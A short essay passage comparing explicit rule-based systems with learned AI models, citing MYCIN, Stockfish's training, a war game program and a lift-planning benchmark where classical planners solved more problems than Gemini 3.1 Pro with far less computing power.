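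Learning also works better where people make good judgements they cannot write down, provided there is plenty of feedback. Stockfish's developers now train its network on hundreds of billions of positions. Medicine in the 1970s had no comparable data, but specialists could state many of their rules, and MYCIN performed as well as the specialists with a few hundred rules. Explicit systems also have an advantage with rare events. Further examples did not fix the war game program, but one sentence in the rules would have.

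Explicit systems used to have a strong advantage on long tasks because learned ones lost track of what they had done. That still seems to be true for robots, but the planning results suggest that this advantage is a poor basis for predicting how future models will perform. The difference in how much computing power they need is more durable. In one of Corrêa and colleagues' domains, which involves moving passengers between floors in a lift, all three classical planners solved all 45 problems on a single processor core, while Gemini 3.1 Pro, running in a data centre, solved 36.
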